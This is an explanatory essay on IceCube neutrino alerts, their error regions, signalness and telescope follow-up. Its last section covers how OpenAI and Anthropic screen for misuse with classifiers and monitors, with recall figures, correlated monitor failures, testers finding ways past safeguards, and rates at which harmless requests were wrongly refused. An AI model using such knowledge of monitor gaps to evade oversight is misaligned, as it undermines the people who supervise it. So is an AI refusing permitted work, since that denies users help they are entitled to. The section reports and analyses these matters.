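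If the slower calculation shows that the event was misidentified background or an instrumental fault, IceCube retracts the alert, normally within hours. One aim of the 2019 upgrade was to reduce retractions, according to *Results from IceCube*. Since October 2022, IceCube has also checked for signals from IceTop, an array of ice tanks on the surface above the detector. If IceTop records a shower of particles at the same moment as the track, a cosmic ray probably produced the muon.

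An alert that passes these checks may still be false. IceCube estimates that about 70% of its alerts are background, but *IceCat-2* (IceCube Collaboration, 2025), an updated catalog of alerts, removed only eight of 348 earlier events as likely background. Most false alerts are never retracted because most atmospheric neutrinos leave no sign that would justify a retraction.

### What the notice tells a telescope

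Both revisions contain the same basic fields, which computers at an observatory can read without human help.

| Field | Content | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Event time | When the light reached the detector | Whether a known flare or explosion coincides, and how much time has passed |
| Position | Best estimate of the direction | Whether the target is above the horizon, and when |
| Error radius | Size of a circle meant to contain the origin, usually with 90% probability | How many images or pointings the search needs |
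| Signalness | Estimated probability that the event came from space | Whether the alert is worth the observing time |
| False alarm rate | How often background alone should produce an alert at least this strong | How many interruptions a given cut-off would allow |
| Energy | Most likely energy of the neutrino | Which explanations to consider afterwards |
| Revision number | 0 for the first notice, 1 for the corrected one | Whether to act now or expect a better position |
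| Alert type | Initial, update or retraction | Whether to start, move or stop |

A separate label marks each alert as real or a test, so that robotic telescopes do not follow up test events.

Vereecken's circular gives a false alarm rate of about 2.04 a year, which means the atmosphere alone should produce an alert at least that strong about twice a year. The rate is easy to misread as the probability that this alert is false, which also depends on how often cosmic neutrinos produce similar alerts. The rate is more useful for planning telescope time. An observatory that can spare two nights a year for false alerts could ignore any alert with a rate above about two a year.

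The neutrino energy published in an alert has limited value for scheduling follow-up and is often too low. The detector may record only part of the muon's track, and the muon may have lost much of its energy before reaching the detector. The published figure is the most likely energy under an assumed distribution of neutrino energies, and the true energy can be much higher.

The error radius simplifies a region that may be elongated or irregular. NASA's guide gives the formula for Revision 1:

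radius = √(right-ascension error × cos(declination) × declination error).

Right ascension and declination are the sky's equivalents of longitude and latitude. The formula includes the cosine because lines of right ascension converge towards the poles. For the April alert, GCN's *icecube 260425a* (2026) lists average 90% errors of 0.575 degrees in right ascension and 0.615 degrees in declination, at a declination of 19.19 degrees. The formula gives a radius of about 0.58 degrees and an area of about one square degree. The circle is a good approximation here because the two errors are similar. For a long, thin region, a circle calculated this way could leave out some of the most probable places and include many improbable ones.

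Since January 2026, Revision 1 has included a map that gives the probability that the neutrino came from each part of the sky. Revision 0 has no map, and its error radius leaves out systematic errors, such as those caused by imperfect knowledge of the ice. In the same month, IceCube began recalculating the signalness and false alarm rate for Revision 1. Before that, an alert could move to a part of the sky with much more background and keep its original signalness. The new calculation uses the corrected direction but still relies on the first energy estimate.

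Alerts are sometimes missing a data field. *ASAS-SN follow-up of IceCube high-energy neutrino alerts* (2022), which covers searches by a network of small survey telescopes, lists two alerts for which IceCube could not estimate the position error. The survey had to leave both out of its analysis because nobody could calculate how much of each alert's region it had observed.

### What signalness measures

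IceCube defines signalness, which newer notices call p_astro, as

signalness(E, δ) = N_signal(E, δ) / (N_signal(E, δ) + N_background(E, δ)).

E is the event's estimated energy, or a related quantity such as the amount of light, and δ is its declination. N_signal is the number of cosmic neutrinos that IceCube expects from that declination with an energy of E or more. N_background is the same count for atmospheric neutrinos and muons. Both numbers come from simulations.

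Because the formula counts every event at or above E, it averages the event with more energetic ones, which are more likely to be cosmic. Signalness is therefore usually higher than the share of cosmic neutrinos among events of the same energy. The rates that the IceCube Collaboration published in 2019 show that this difference is large for Bronze alerts.

| Expected events per year | Cosmic | Background | Precision |
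|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 6.6 | 6.1 | 52% |
| Bronze only | 2.8 | 14.7 | 16% |
| All alerts | 9.4 | 20.8 | 31% |

IceCube chose the Bronze threshold so that about 30% of all events above it, including the Gold ones, would be real. Only about 16% of the Bronze events alone are real. But an event just above the Bronze threshold gets a signalness of around 30%, because the formula also counts the Gold events.

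NASA's guide gives rounded purities of 50% for Gold alerts and 15% for alerts that are only Bronze. It gives the average signalness of the Bronze-only group as about 30%, and warns readers not to confuse this with purity. IceCube's own circulars don't make this distinction. Zegarelli's and Vereecken's both state that "the average astrophysical neutrino purity for Bronze alerts is 30%", which would lead an astronomer to think a Bronze alert is twice as likely to be real as it actually is.

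The mistake could change a decision, because by the threshold formula with h = 0, a real case must be worth a little over three times the cost of the observation to justify the observation at 30%, but nearly seven times at 15%.

IceCube now sends about 10 Gold and 16 Bronze alerts a year, of which about five Gold and two or three Bronze should be cosmic neutrinos. A telescope that follows only Gold alerts makes two checks for each cosmic neutrino and misses about a third of those IceCube announces. Following Bronze alerts as well catches the rest, at nearly seven checks each. Before the 2019 upgrade, IceCube sent only about one alert every six weeks, with a precision of roughly 25%, and some alerts had no signalness value.

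*IceCat-1* (2023), IceCube's first catalog of alerts, notes that IceCube grades alerts by signalness after selecting them by other criteria. Some tracks with high signalness never become alerts because they fail one of those criteria.

All these percentages also depend on IceCube's assumption that the number of cosmic neutrinos per unit of energy falls as E^−2.19, or by a factof about 4.6 with each doubling of energy. More recent measurements of muon tracks suggest a steeper fall, so the real precision of Gold alerts may differ from 50%. The IceCube Collaboration plans to use an updated value in future catalogs but has not yet worked out how it would affect the grades.

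### How IceCube recalibrated its error regions

Until September 2024, IceCube's 90% regions did not reliably contain the neutrino's true direction 90% of the time. *Improvements in the Reconstruction of IceCube Realtime Alerts* (IceCube Collaboration, 2025) explains the fault and the remedy.

The old method, called Millipede, treated a muon's track as a chain of separate bursts of light. For each point on the sky, it calculated a likelihood, which measures how well that direction explains the recorded light. The published region contained every point that fitted nearly as well as the best one, but it was hard to decide how much worse a point could fit and still be included.

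The standard statistical method uses twice the difference between the log-likelihoods at the best-fit and true directions. Under certain conditions, Wilks' theorem implies that this value will be less than 1.39 half the time and less than 4.61 nine times out of ten. Those two numbers would mark the edges of the 50% and 90% regions.

An earlier study had found that Millipede did not meet the conditions. Many regions drawn with the standard limits were extremely small, and too many missed the true direction. IceCube had therefore taken its limits from repeated simulations of a single event, which gave 22.2 and 64.2. These limits made most regions much larger, but they did not suit other events. A "90%" region therefore might not have a 90% chance of containing the source, and the actual chance was unknown.

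To test possible replacements, IceCube simulated 100 events with a wide range of energies and directions, each of which would have triggered an alert. It then simulated each event another 100 times, keeping the muon's energy losses the same but varying the optical properties of the ice. The physicists knew the true direction in every simulation, so they could count how often a region contained it. A correct 50% region should contain the true direction in about half of the repeats for every event, not just on average across events.

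An improved version of Millipede came close to this standard. The other candidate, SplineMPE, produced regions two to three times smaller, but for some energetic events they contained the true direction much less often than they should have. SplineMPE assumes that a muon gives off light evenly along its track, an assumption that becomes less accurate as the energy rises.

The physicists also moved the simulated sensors sideways by random distances, typically a metre or two, to imitate errors in the recorded sensor positions. The new Millipede's results hardly changed, but SplineMPE became less precise by 0.1 to 0.2 degrees. IceCube now blurs SplineMPE's results by 0.2 degrees to allow for this.

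IceCube decided to use SplineMPE for events that deposit less than 50 TeV (trillion electronvolts) of energy in the detector, because its regions are small and trustworthy at those energies. It uses the new Millipede for the rest, and for all tracks that begin inside the detector. The physicists chose 50 TeV because, at that energy, more than a tenth of SplineMPE's supposed 90% regions would have contained the true direction less than half the time.

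The change made the 50% regions about five times smaller and the 90% regions about four times smaller. This matters most for telescopes with a narrow view. The Roman telescope's camera would need at least 22 pointings to cover the old median 90% region of 6.2 square degrees, but five for the new median of 1.3. Smaller regions also contain fewer candidate sources. *Fermi-LAT follow-up observations in seven years of real-time high-energy neutrino alerts* (2024) examined 101 alerts from the years before the change and found that 40 of the regions contained more than one known gamma-ray source.

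Kocevski and colleagues write that astronomers receive the improved positions within about a minute. But according to IceCube's own descriptions, the new methods apply to Revision 1, so a telescope that responds immediately still uses the rougher first position.

IceCube also applied the new methods to its old alerts. Of 340 positions, half moved by less than 0.55 degrees and 90% by less than 1.62 degrees. The median shift was almost as large as the radius of a new 90% region (0.64 degrees for a circle of 1.3 square degrees), and a tenth of the shifts were at least 2.5 times that radius. The galaxy TXS 0506+056, the best-known candidate source, stayed inside its alert's 90% region, but three tidal disruption events that astronomers had linked to neutrinos ended up well outside theirs.

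### Other alerts, public and private

Besides the Gold and Bronze tracks, IceCube publishes about eight alerts a year for compact balls of light. These are more likely to be cosmic, but their error radii range from 2 to 20 degrees. Another public channel combines neutrino data with gamma-ray data and sends four to eight alerts a year, about seven hours after the event.

Another channel covers clusters of neutrinos that would not warrant an alert individually. Several weak events from one direction within a short period may indicate a flare, even if each could easily have come from the atmosphere. IceCube's predecessor, AMANDA, began sending such alerts to gamma-ray telescopes in the 2000s under private agreements.

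*Sentinel of the extraordinary* (IceCube Collaboration, 2023) describes how the search works. When a new event fits a possible source better than it fits the background, the software looks back up to 180 days, tries different starting dates for a flare, and keeps the one that gives the strongest excess of neutrinos. It then compares this excess with the results of the same search on data whose arrival times have been scrambled, so that any clusters are due to chance. If the excess is unusual enough, IceCube alerts its partner telescopes.

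The search monitors a list of known galaxies and also scans the whole sky. For the listed galaxies, it sends an alert at a significance of 3 sigma, which a single test would reach by chance about once in 740 tries. The whole-sky scan requires 4.2 sigma because it makes far more comparisons. Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *IceCube neutrino point-source searches*, give false alarm rates of 22 a year for the list and one a year for the whole sky.

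Such figures can overstate the evidence. In 11.5 years of data, the strongest flare from a listed galaxy reached 4.84 sigma on its own. After the physicists allowed for all the galaxies and times they had searched, this fell to 1.81 sigma, a level chance would reach about 3.5% of the time. The strongest flare in the whole-sky search reached 4.90 sigma, but chance alone would produce one at least as strong in 48% of such searches. IceCube's data alone therefore show no convincing flare, and a cluster alert is mainly useful for deciding where to look for gamma rays. One of the whole-sky alerts later disappeared because some of its events came from periods that failed the slower quality checks.

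Private channels let IceCube match alerts to each partner's capacity. In a related program described by Aartsen and colleagues, IceCube looked for two or more neutrinos within 100 seconds. It set a separate cut-off for each telescope so that the Swift satellite would receive at most three alerts a year and two optical projects at most seven each. It could also hold back an alert if the telescope could not see the position.

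For clusters, IceCube also withholds further alerts about a source until its significance has fallen below the threshold and risen above it again. This avoids sending the partners too many messages, and it stops IceCube's physicists from learning too much about data they intend to analyze without preconceptions. But a partner who ignored a weak first alert would not find out that the flare had grown stronger.

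In *New Public Neutrino Alerts for Clusters of IceCube Events* (July 2025), the IceCube Collaboration proposed ending both the muting and the secrecy for the listed sources. Anyone could follow a source's significance on a website, and IceCube would send a new notice whenever that significance crossed one of three thresholds. Background should cross the lowest threshold about 20 times a year, the middle one slightly more than once a year, and the highest about once in 20 years. One reason for the change was that some likely neutrino sources may absorb their own gamma rays, which would make the partner telescopes the wrong instruments for finding them.

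The collaboration hoped to launch the public version of the cluster alerts by the end of 2025, but it seems to have missed that date. In September 2026 Abbasi and colleagues still described the alerts as "sent privately", and NASA's guide does not list them among the public ones. *GFU-cluster alerts in IceCube and Extension to joint IC-KM3NeT* (Mancina, 2026), a talk announced for May 2026, covers further development of the alerts and early work on combining them with data from KM3NeT, a neutrino detector in the Mediterranean.

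## What telescopes found when they followed the alerts

At the rates given earlier, IceCube had sent roughly 200 public alerts for single neutrinos by the middle of 2026. Astronomers had linked one of these neutrinos to a flaring galaxy in real time, and Kocevski and colleagues put the rate at about one association per decade. By the threshold formula, a telescope that followed every alert at this yield would break even only if one success were worth about 200 observations.

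### The neutrino of 22 September 2017

The successful alert looked ordinary when it arrived. The neutrino had an energy of about 290 TeV and a signalness of 57%, so it was only slightly more likely than not to have come from space. Its localisation region contained the blazar TXS 0506+056 (a blazar is a galaxy whose central black hole fires a jet of particles almost straight at the Earth), which was in the middle of a months-long gamma-ray flare.

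| Date in 2017 | Event | Would a few days' delay have mattered? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | IceCube sends a first position 43 seconds after the neutrino arrives | Only if the source had faded quickly |
| 22–23 September | The Swift satellite looks for X-rays; H.E.S.S. and VERITAS look for gamma rays and detect none | Only if the source had faded quickly |
| 23 September | IceCube publishes a corrected position, about four hours after the neutrino | No |
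| 28 September | The Fermi team announces that TXS 0506+056 is flaring | No, though an earlier notice would have helped |
| 28 September to 4 October | MAGIC, a pair of gamma-ray telescopes in the Canary Islands, detects the blazar in about 13 hours of observation | No, as long as the flare continued |
| Following weeks | X-ray, optical and radio telescopes measure the flare | No, as long as the flare continued |

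Judging by the dates, the quick release of the neutrino's coordinates helped less than Kocevski and colleagues suggest when they credit it with part of the success. Fermi's main telescope scans the whole sky every three hours, so it had recorded the flare before anyone knew about the neutrino, and the Fermi team only had to compare the position with existing data. The two gamma-ray telescopes that responded within a day found nothing. MAGIC succeeded with a longer observation that began six days after the neutrino, once the Fermi notice had identified which object to watch.

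On the first night, nobody knew whether the source was a months-long flare or an afterglow that would be gone by morning, and only a prompt search could have caught an afterglow. It turned out not to be an afterglow, and an alert that arrived a day late would probably still have led to the discovery of TXS 0506+056 as the likely source. A prompt public notice may still have helped by drawing many teams to the same patch of sky at once. The X-ray measurements from that campaign later proved crucial for modelling how the blazar might have produced the neutrino.

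IceCube and its partners published the case in July 2018 and put the evidence at about 3 sigma, after allowing for the roughly 50 other IceCube events that could have produced a similar match. IceCube also searched its stored data for earlier neutrinos from the same direction and found a 3.5 sigma excess between September 2014 and March 2015, independent of the 2017 event. This strengthens the case for the blazar, but astronomers saw no comparable gamma-ray flare in those months, so the two episodes are hard to explain in the same way. The archival search used no telescope time and could have taken place in any year.

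### Four gamma-ray groups look for a second case

Abhir and colleagues report on attempts to repeat this success from just after the TXS 0506+056 neutrino until January 2021. Their study covers the follow-up programs of H.E.S.S., VERITAS, MAGIC and FACT, a small robotic telescope next to MAGIC. All four detect gamma rays indirectly, from brief flashes of blue light in the atmosphere, so they work only at night and mostly without bright moonlight. When several groups had observed the same object, the researchers combined the data to set a joint limit on how bright it could have been.

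IceCube sent 62 alerts for single neutrinos in that period, and 12 of them (19%) were followed up by at least one group. Half of all observations, including those that followed private alerts for clusters of neutrinos, began within a day, and few began more than a week later. FACT responded fastest, starting 53 and 63 seconds after two alerts in autumn 2019. Each group spent about 20 hours on the public alerts. No group detected gamma rays from the neutrino directions or from the candidate sources nearby. IceCube later retracted one of the 12 alerts, on which FACT had spent an hour.

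The groups spent most of their time on alerts that had a candidate source in their region. Of the roughly 74 hours of usable observations listed in the study, about 64 went to six such alerts, or nearly 11 hours each. The other six alerts received about an hour and a half each. Three groups spent a combined 27 hours on a November 2020 alert whose region contained a known gamma-ray blazar.

Telescopes spent more time following up alerts than their usable hours show. After an alert in November 2017, FACT observed for 19 hours, but only four were usable. It spent the first 3.3 hours on a position that IceCube then corrected, and bad weather ruined most of the rest.

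The 12 attempts found nothing, but this is weak evidence that there were no flares to detect. Ten of the alerts have published signalness values, which add up to 5.6, so probably only about six of the neutrinos came from space. If one in three cosmic neutrinos came with a detectable gamma-ray flare, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing none in six attempts. The study is stronger evidence that most cosmic neutrinos don't come with such flares.

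Gamma-ray telescopes may also be unable to detect some sources, because the gamma rays may not escape the source or survive the journey to Earth. A Gold alert in July 2019 covered a region containing PKS 1502+106, a very distant blazar that several theorists have proposed as the neutrino's source. MAGIC observed it for 3.1 hours the next day and detected nothing, but the resulting limit on its gamma-ray emission was too weak to rule out either of the two models that Abhir and colleagues compared with it.

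### How a telescope decides to interrupt its schedule

Each group makes most of the decision in advance by setting aside hours for neutrino work and writing rules that a computer can apply when an alert arrives.

| Telescope | Time for neutrino follow-up | Main rule for an automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | About 40 dark hours and 20 moonlit hours a year | Gold alerts at least 30 degrees above the horizon and 30 degrees from the Moon |
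| VERITAS | About 45 dark hours a year | IceCube alerts at least 40 degrees above the horizon, for an initial three hours |
| H.E.S.S. | About 20 hours a year, which a committee awards in competition | Most alerts that the program accepts trigger the telescopes automatically |
| FACT | One hour for each automatic response | Alerts at least 45 degrees above the horizon, if moonlight is not too strong |

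People handle the cases that the rules leave open. At MAGIC, astronomers schedule Bronze and cluster alerts by hand, based on the signalness, the weather, how long the position will be visible and whether the region contains a plausible source. If FACT cannot observe a position immediately but could later that night or the next, its software telephones an expert, who decides whether to schedule it.

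VERITAS requires stronger evidence for a late observation than for an immediate one. If an alert arrives during the day in Arizona, VERITAS can follow it up as much as 24 hours later, but only if the alert's signalness is above 90% and its position is known to within a degree, or if the region contains a promising gamma-ray source. This fits the earlier result that the probability needed to justify a check rises as the benefit of checking falls. The rule is also strict, since only one of the ten signalness values in the joint study was close to 90%.

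An interruption always displaces another observation. FACT mainly monitors a few bright blazars night after night, so an hour spent following up a neutrino leaves a gap in those records. At H.E.S.S., time awarded for neutrino follow-up is unavailable for other teams' proposals. The loss is small if the displaced target is steady and the telescope can return to it the next night. It is larger if the observation had to coincide with a satellite's, or if the target was itself a short-lived event.

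A shortage of allotted hours probably does not explain why the groups followed so few alerts. If MAGIC's current allowance had applied throughout the study, it would have had about 200 hours. It collected about 33 usable hours on public and cluster alerts combined, and bad weather is unlikely to account for all of the difference. Many alert positions must have been below the horizon, in the daytime sky or too close to the Moon. After one alert in October 2018, FACT had to wait three days because, for safety reasons, its operators do not run it remotely at full moon.

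Kocevski and colleagues propose a shared plan for future alerts that would use the scarcest resources last. It favours alerts with high signalness, regions of about one square degree, and a source already known to be active at another wavelength. Wide-view instruments would search the region in the first 24 hours. Over the next week, larger telescopes would take spectra of the best candidates, splitting their light into colours to identify the type of object. Only candidates that still looked interesting would get repeated observations over two weeks, and only compelling ones would get months of monitoring.

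### The optical search with ZTF

Stein and colleagues used ZTF to follow up 24 neutrinos between 2018 and the end of 2021. IceCube's alert rates imply that it sent a little under 80 alerts in that time, so ZTF followed roughly a third, a larger share than the four gamma-ray groups followed in total. The team favoured alerts with high signalness and well-measured positions. The areas it searched averaged about 6.4 square degrees, a small part of ZTF's field of view.

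Because ZTF's view is so wide, taking the pictures is the easy part. The optical sky is full of objects that change brightness for reasons unrelated to neutrinos, and ZTF's software found about seven candidates per alert that a person had to review. Some of those then needed a spectrum from a larger telescope. Kocevski and colleagues describe a severe shortage of telescope time for spectra, so taking a spectrum of a false candidate displaces more valuable work than taking the pictures did.

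One search can also trigger another. In September 2019, FACT and MAGIC observed the part of the sky a neutrino had come from. ZTF then reported a possible supernova half a degree away, and MAGIC observed it two days after that report but detected nothing.

In October 2023, ZTF searched the 4.3-square-degree region of another alert and found a supernova, SN 2023uqf. Spectra from two larger telescopes confirmed that it was a supernova but could not show that it had produced the neutrino. Kocevski and colleagues recommend this campaign as a template, but their white paper lists only TXS 0506+056 as a real-time association, so they apparently do not consider the supernova as strong a case.

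### Three flares that no longer match their neutrinos

ZTF's best-known results came from flares at the centers of galaxies. AT2019dsg, a tidal disruption event, lay inside the published region of a Gold alert from 1 October 2019. In 2021, astronomers estimated the probability of such a coincidence at less than 0.2%. They later linked two similar flares, AT2019fdr and AT2019aalc, to other neutrinos. In each case the neutrino arrived more than three months after the flare peaked in visible and ultraviolet light, and theorists developed models to explain the delay.

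These three flares ended up well outside their neutrinos' 90% regions when IceCube recalculated its old positions. The IceCube Collaboration concluded in 2025 that this effectively rules out the associations. Some of the flares had been near the edge of the original regions, where a modest error in the boundary can change whether a flare counts as a match.

The 0.2% probability of coincidence assumed that the published region was correct. Given how unreliable the old regions turned out to be, the chance that IceCube had drawn this one badly was probably much larger than 0.2%, so the uncertainty was mostly about the position rather than coincidence. Correcting the region took about four years.

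A separate test gives some support to the withdrawal. *Search for Neutrinos from Tidal Disruption Events with IceCube* (Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant excess of neutrinos in IceCube's stored data from 89 tidal disruption events, individually or as a group. AT2019dsg was among the 89. The search left out the other two flares because astronomers disagree about what they were. One may have been an unusually bright supernova, and the other an outburst from an already active galaxy.

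This search alone could not rule out AT2019dsg as a neutrino source. Its upper limit is 2.5 times higher than the number of neutrinos that theory predicts, so the flare could have produced the predicted number without the search detecting them. Abbasi and colleagues also estimate that tidal disruption events without a jet aimed at the Earth produce at most 14.7% of cosmic neutrinos, though that limit depends on uncertain assumptions about how common such events were in the past. Tidal disruption events may therefore still be a source of neutrinos, even though the best individual examples no longer support the link.

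After the same recalculation, TXS 0506+056 was still inside the 90% region but no longer inside the 50% region. This should not count heavily against it, because if the regions are accurate, a true source will lie between the two boundaries 40% of the time.

### How often a match is luck

The IceCube Collaboration counted how many of its 365 alerts had a known source inside their new 90% regions. To estimate how many matches chance alone would produce, it repeated the count 1,000 times, giving every alert a random right ascension each time.

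| Catalog | Alerts with a match | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi gamma-ray sources (4FGL-DR4) | 93 | 89 |
| Fermi sources at higher energies (3FHL) | 29 | 28 |
| HAWC gamma-ray sources (3HWC) | 2 | 2 |
| Very-high-energy gamma-ray sources (TeVCat) | 6 | 5 |
| Swift X-ray sources | 35 | 32 |

About a quarter of alerts have a Fermi source in their region, which is about the share expected if IceCube's directions were random. An astronomer who finds such a source therefore learns almost nothing about where the neutrino came from. The gamma-ray groups still gave most of their time to regions with candidate sources. That can be sensible, because astronomers can observe a single known object for longer and in more depth, but the candidate's presence does not make the alert more likely to be real.

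The totals also limit how many neutrinos these sources can produce. About 113 of the 365 alerts should be cosmic. If half of those neutrinos came from sources in the main Fermi catalog, there would be nearly 40 extra matches, after allowing for the regions that would have contained a Fermi source anyway. IceCube found four extra, which could easily be chance.

TXS 0506+056 stood out because it was flaring, and far fewer regions contain a source that is unusually bright at the right time. Even a well-timed flare may be unrelated to the neutrino. In January 2020, the day after a neutrino arrived, Swift found that a blazar in the neutrino's region was brighter in X-rays than in any Swift observation of it since 2012. MAGIC and VERITAS together observed the blazar for about 12 hours and detected nothing. Abhir and colleagues cite two groups of theorists who think the X-ray flare and the neutrino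 are very unlikely to be directly connected.

Some sources always shine, so astronomers need records from before an alert to interpret a detection made after it. In March 2019, after an alert for a cluster of neutrinos, H.E.S.S. detected gamma rays from the galaxy 1ES 1312-423 in 2.6 hours. The galaxy was about as bright as in observations between 2004 and 2010, so the detection showed no sign of a flare. After another cluster alert, in August 2020, Swift found the galaxy OC 457 at its faintest in 13 years of X-ray observations.

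Researchers can also create a match by choosing what to count after seeing the data. Urata and Huang (2026), in *A pilot submillimeter search for IceCube neutrino counterparts*, are unusually open about this risk. They used a telescope that detects submillimetre waves, which lie between infrared and radio and reveal galaxies hidden by dust. After a 2021 alert, they found a bright, distant, dusty galaxy, so they checked whether other neutrinos came from similar objects. Of 51 past events with well-measured positions, four had a galaxy from one catalog in the area of sky the neutrino could have come from, while 0.7 would be expected by chance.

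The probability of getting four or more matches by luck is about 0.4% if this is treated as the only possible comparison. It rises to 1.4% after allowing for the different limits on region size that the researchers could have chosen. But they chose this catalog after a broader exploratory search, for which the corresponding probability is 13%. A second catalog of distant dusty galaxies gave four matches, against 3.5 expected by chance. The association may be real, but testing it properly will require new alerts.

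### What the record can show about speed

No one has independently confirmed the origin of any high-energy neutrino. If a telescope finds nothing, the alert may have been false, the source may have been too faint, or it may have faded before the telescope observed it. If the telescope finds a possible source, the match may be a coincidence. The follow-up record therefore cannot measure the precision of IceCube's alerts, and it gives only indirect evidence about the value of sending them quickly.

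The strongest candidates so far did not require a fast response. TXS 0506+056 flared for months. The other leading source, the galaxy NGC 1068, was found at 4.2 sigma in a search of stored IceCube data, not through an alert. A third candidate, the active galaxy NGC 7469, lies inside the regions of two neutrinos that arrived a year apart, and unlike the three flares, it stayed inside both after the positions changed. The dusty galaxy that Urata and Huang found does not vary, so a telescope could have discovered it at any time.

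But this pattern may be due more to the telescopes' delays than to the neutrinos' sources, because programs that usually start observing hours or days late will mostly find things that last for months. In the joint gamma-ray study, very few observations began within 100 seconds, and some of those alerts were probably false. The record would look much the same if many cosmic neutrinos came from sources that fade within an hour.

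At least one possible source disappeared. On 19 January 2022, 3.7 days after a Bronze alert, Urata and Huang detected a point of submillimetre light more than five times as strong as the noise. They planned a second observation at once, but bad weather prevented it. This delay did the most damage, because it came when astronomers knew exactly where to look. When the telescope looked again on 30 and 31 January, the light had faded to less than about half its original strength, and a much more sensitive search in 2024 also found nothing. The pattern is consistent with an afterglow, but two more weeks of data might have shown something else.

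A better test of whether speed matters would compare prompt observations of alert regions with equally prompt ones of random patches of sky. If short-lived sources produce neutrinos, fading objects should turn up more often in the alert regions, and the difference should shrink as the delay grows. Since about 70% of alerts are false, the test would need many more rapid observations than telescopes have made so far. For now, the argument for sending the first notice within a minute rests mainly on the physics of afterglows and on how little effort it takes to send one. The argument for interrupting a telescope that quickly is weaker, because the interruption takes time from other observations and no confirmed success on record has depended on it.

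## How AI companies pass a misuse flag to a human reviewer

AI companies run two kinds of misuse monitor. One checks a reply as the model writes it and can block it within seconds, without involving a person. The other raises a flag about a conversation or an account, which someone may read later. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much more about the first kind than the second.

When a company blocks a reply by mistake, the user usually loses one answer. That might count as 1 unit of harm on the invented scale used earlier, where reading a private conversation did 10 units and a mistaken police visit did 500. If blocking takes almost no company resources and stopping a real case is worth 1,000 units, a block is worthwhile whenever the chance of misuse exceeds about 0.1%. A company can therefore block a reply on evidence far too weak to justify a ban or a referral.

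Some measures fall in between. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. The company may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Each ended chat then counts as evidence about the user. As with the repeated remark in the earlier example, several ended chats may reflect only one ambiguous fact, such as a novelist returning to the same violent draft.

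### A cheap screen in front of a stronger model

Running a powerful model on every message would be expensive, so both companies use a cheap screen to choose which messages the powerful model reads. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this process for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks.

A fast classifier first scans the messages in every conversation and decides only whether they concern either subject. If they do, they go to a "safety reasoner", a language model that OpenAI trained for this job. The reasoner compares the reply with a list of threats and blocks the reply if it falls into a high-risk category.

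For riskier uses, OpenAI adds an activation classifier, which examines the calculations inside the model as it writes. If the classifier predicts harmful content, the system stops showing the reply to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The reply then resumes or ends. This mostly removes the need to choose between acting now and waiting for better evidence, because the harm cannot happen during the check and a harmless user waits only a moment. Astronomers cannot pause a source, which keeps fading while IceCube recalculates its position.

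Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar arrangement for cyberattacks. A probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity, and passes anything that seems related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. That model decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's output into account. On most interfaces, an older, less capable model answers the flagged request instead.

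The savings can be large. Suppose the screen costs 1 unit per message, the stronger model costs 100, and the screen passes on 2% of messages. Checking 100 messages then costs 300 units, compared with 10,000 if the stronger model checked them all.

A harmful message that the screen misses never reaches the stronger model, so the screen needs very high recall, though its precision can be poor. High recall is easier to achieve when the screen tests only for a topic. A virology student's homework and a weapon-maker's question both go to the second model, which has to tell them apart. The two stages are also less likely to make the same mistakes because they test for different things. Similarly, OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers so that the safeguards do not all fail together.

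All of these steps are automated. If an account reaches a certain level of biological, chemical or cyber risk, OpenAI may give it a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases, manual review."

### How often the monitors are right

OpenAI used the same two-stage design for its GPT-5.6 models, released before Astra. In the models' system card, OpenAI reports the monitors' recall on a deliberately difficult set of examples, separately for users' prompts and the models' replies.

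| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on replies | Overall recall | Overall recall if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The last column is calculated from the others, on the assumption that the overall figure counts a case as caught if either check catches it. Two checks with independent errors would have missed about 1% of the biology cases and 5% of the cybersecurity cases. The real system missed 5% and 19%, roughly four times as many. In cybersecurity, checking the prompts added less than one percentage point to the share caught by checking the replies. The two checks seem to fail on many of the same cases, so running both provides much less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

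These figures may not match recall in everyday use. The test set combines borderline conversations from real traffic, cases that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. Recall may be higher on more obvious cases, but the set cannot include kinds of misuse that nobody has found or imagined.

Recall is also likely to be lower against skilled opponents. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute, who had more access than ordinary users, found general ways past GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing. OpenAI worked to close the gaps they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar gaps. Four private testing companies later examined Astra's safeguards and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness.

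The GPT-5.6 results don't include precision, but an outside test of Astra gives some idea of the false positive rate. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested the model together with its safeguards, and OpenAI published the results. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, precision would have dropped from about 6% to under 2%. A lower cut-off would raise both refusal rates, although the detectors may have changed in other ways too. The test also counted partial refusals by the model itself, so it doesn't measure the monitors alone.

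Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing that more than 95% of Claude Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker model. If 4% of sessions did switch and one session in 1,000 involved real misuse, only one switch in 40 would have stopped any misuse, even if every misuse session triggered a switch.

The safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic accepts this because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks. The threshold formula supports the decision, since stopping a real case is more valuable when the model is more capable, which makes a block worthwhile at a lower probability. OpenAI made a similar choice, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including some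 that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity, but gives no rate.

By the earlier invented numbers, a precision of 2% is more than enough to block a user and just enough to have a person read the conversation, but far below the 33% needed to call the police. The stages after the flag therefore have to remove nearly all the remaining false positives before anyone calls the police. There is even less evidence for planned violence, because OpenAI gives no error rates in its account of how it detects and reviews such cases.

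### From a flag to a ban or a referral at OpenAI

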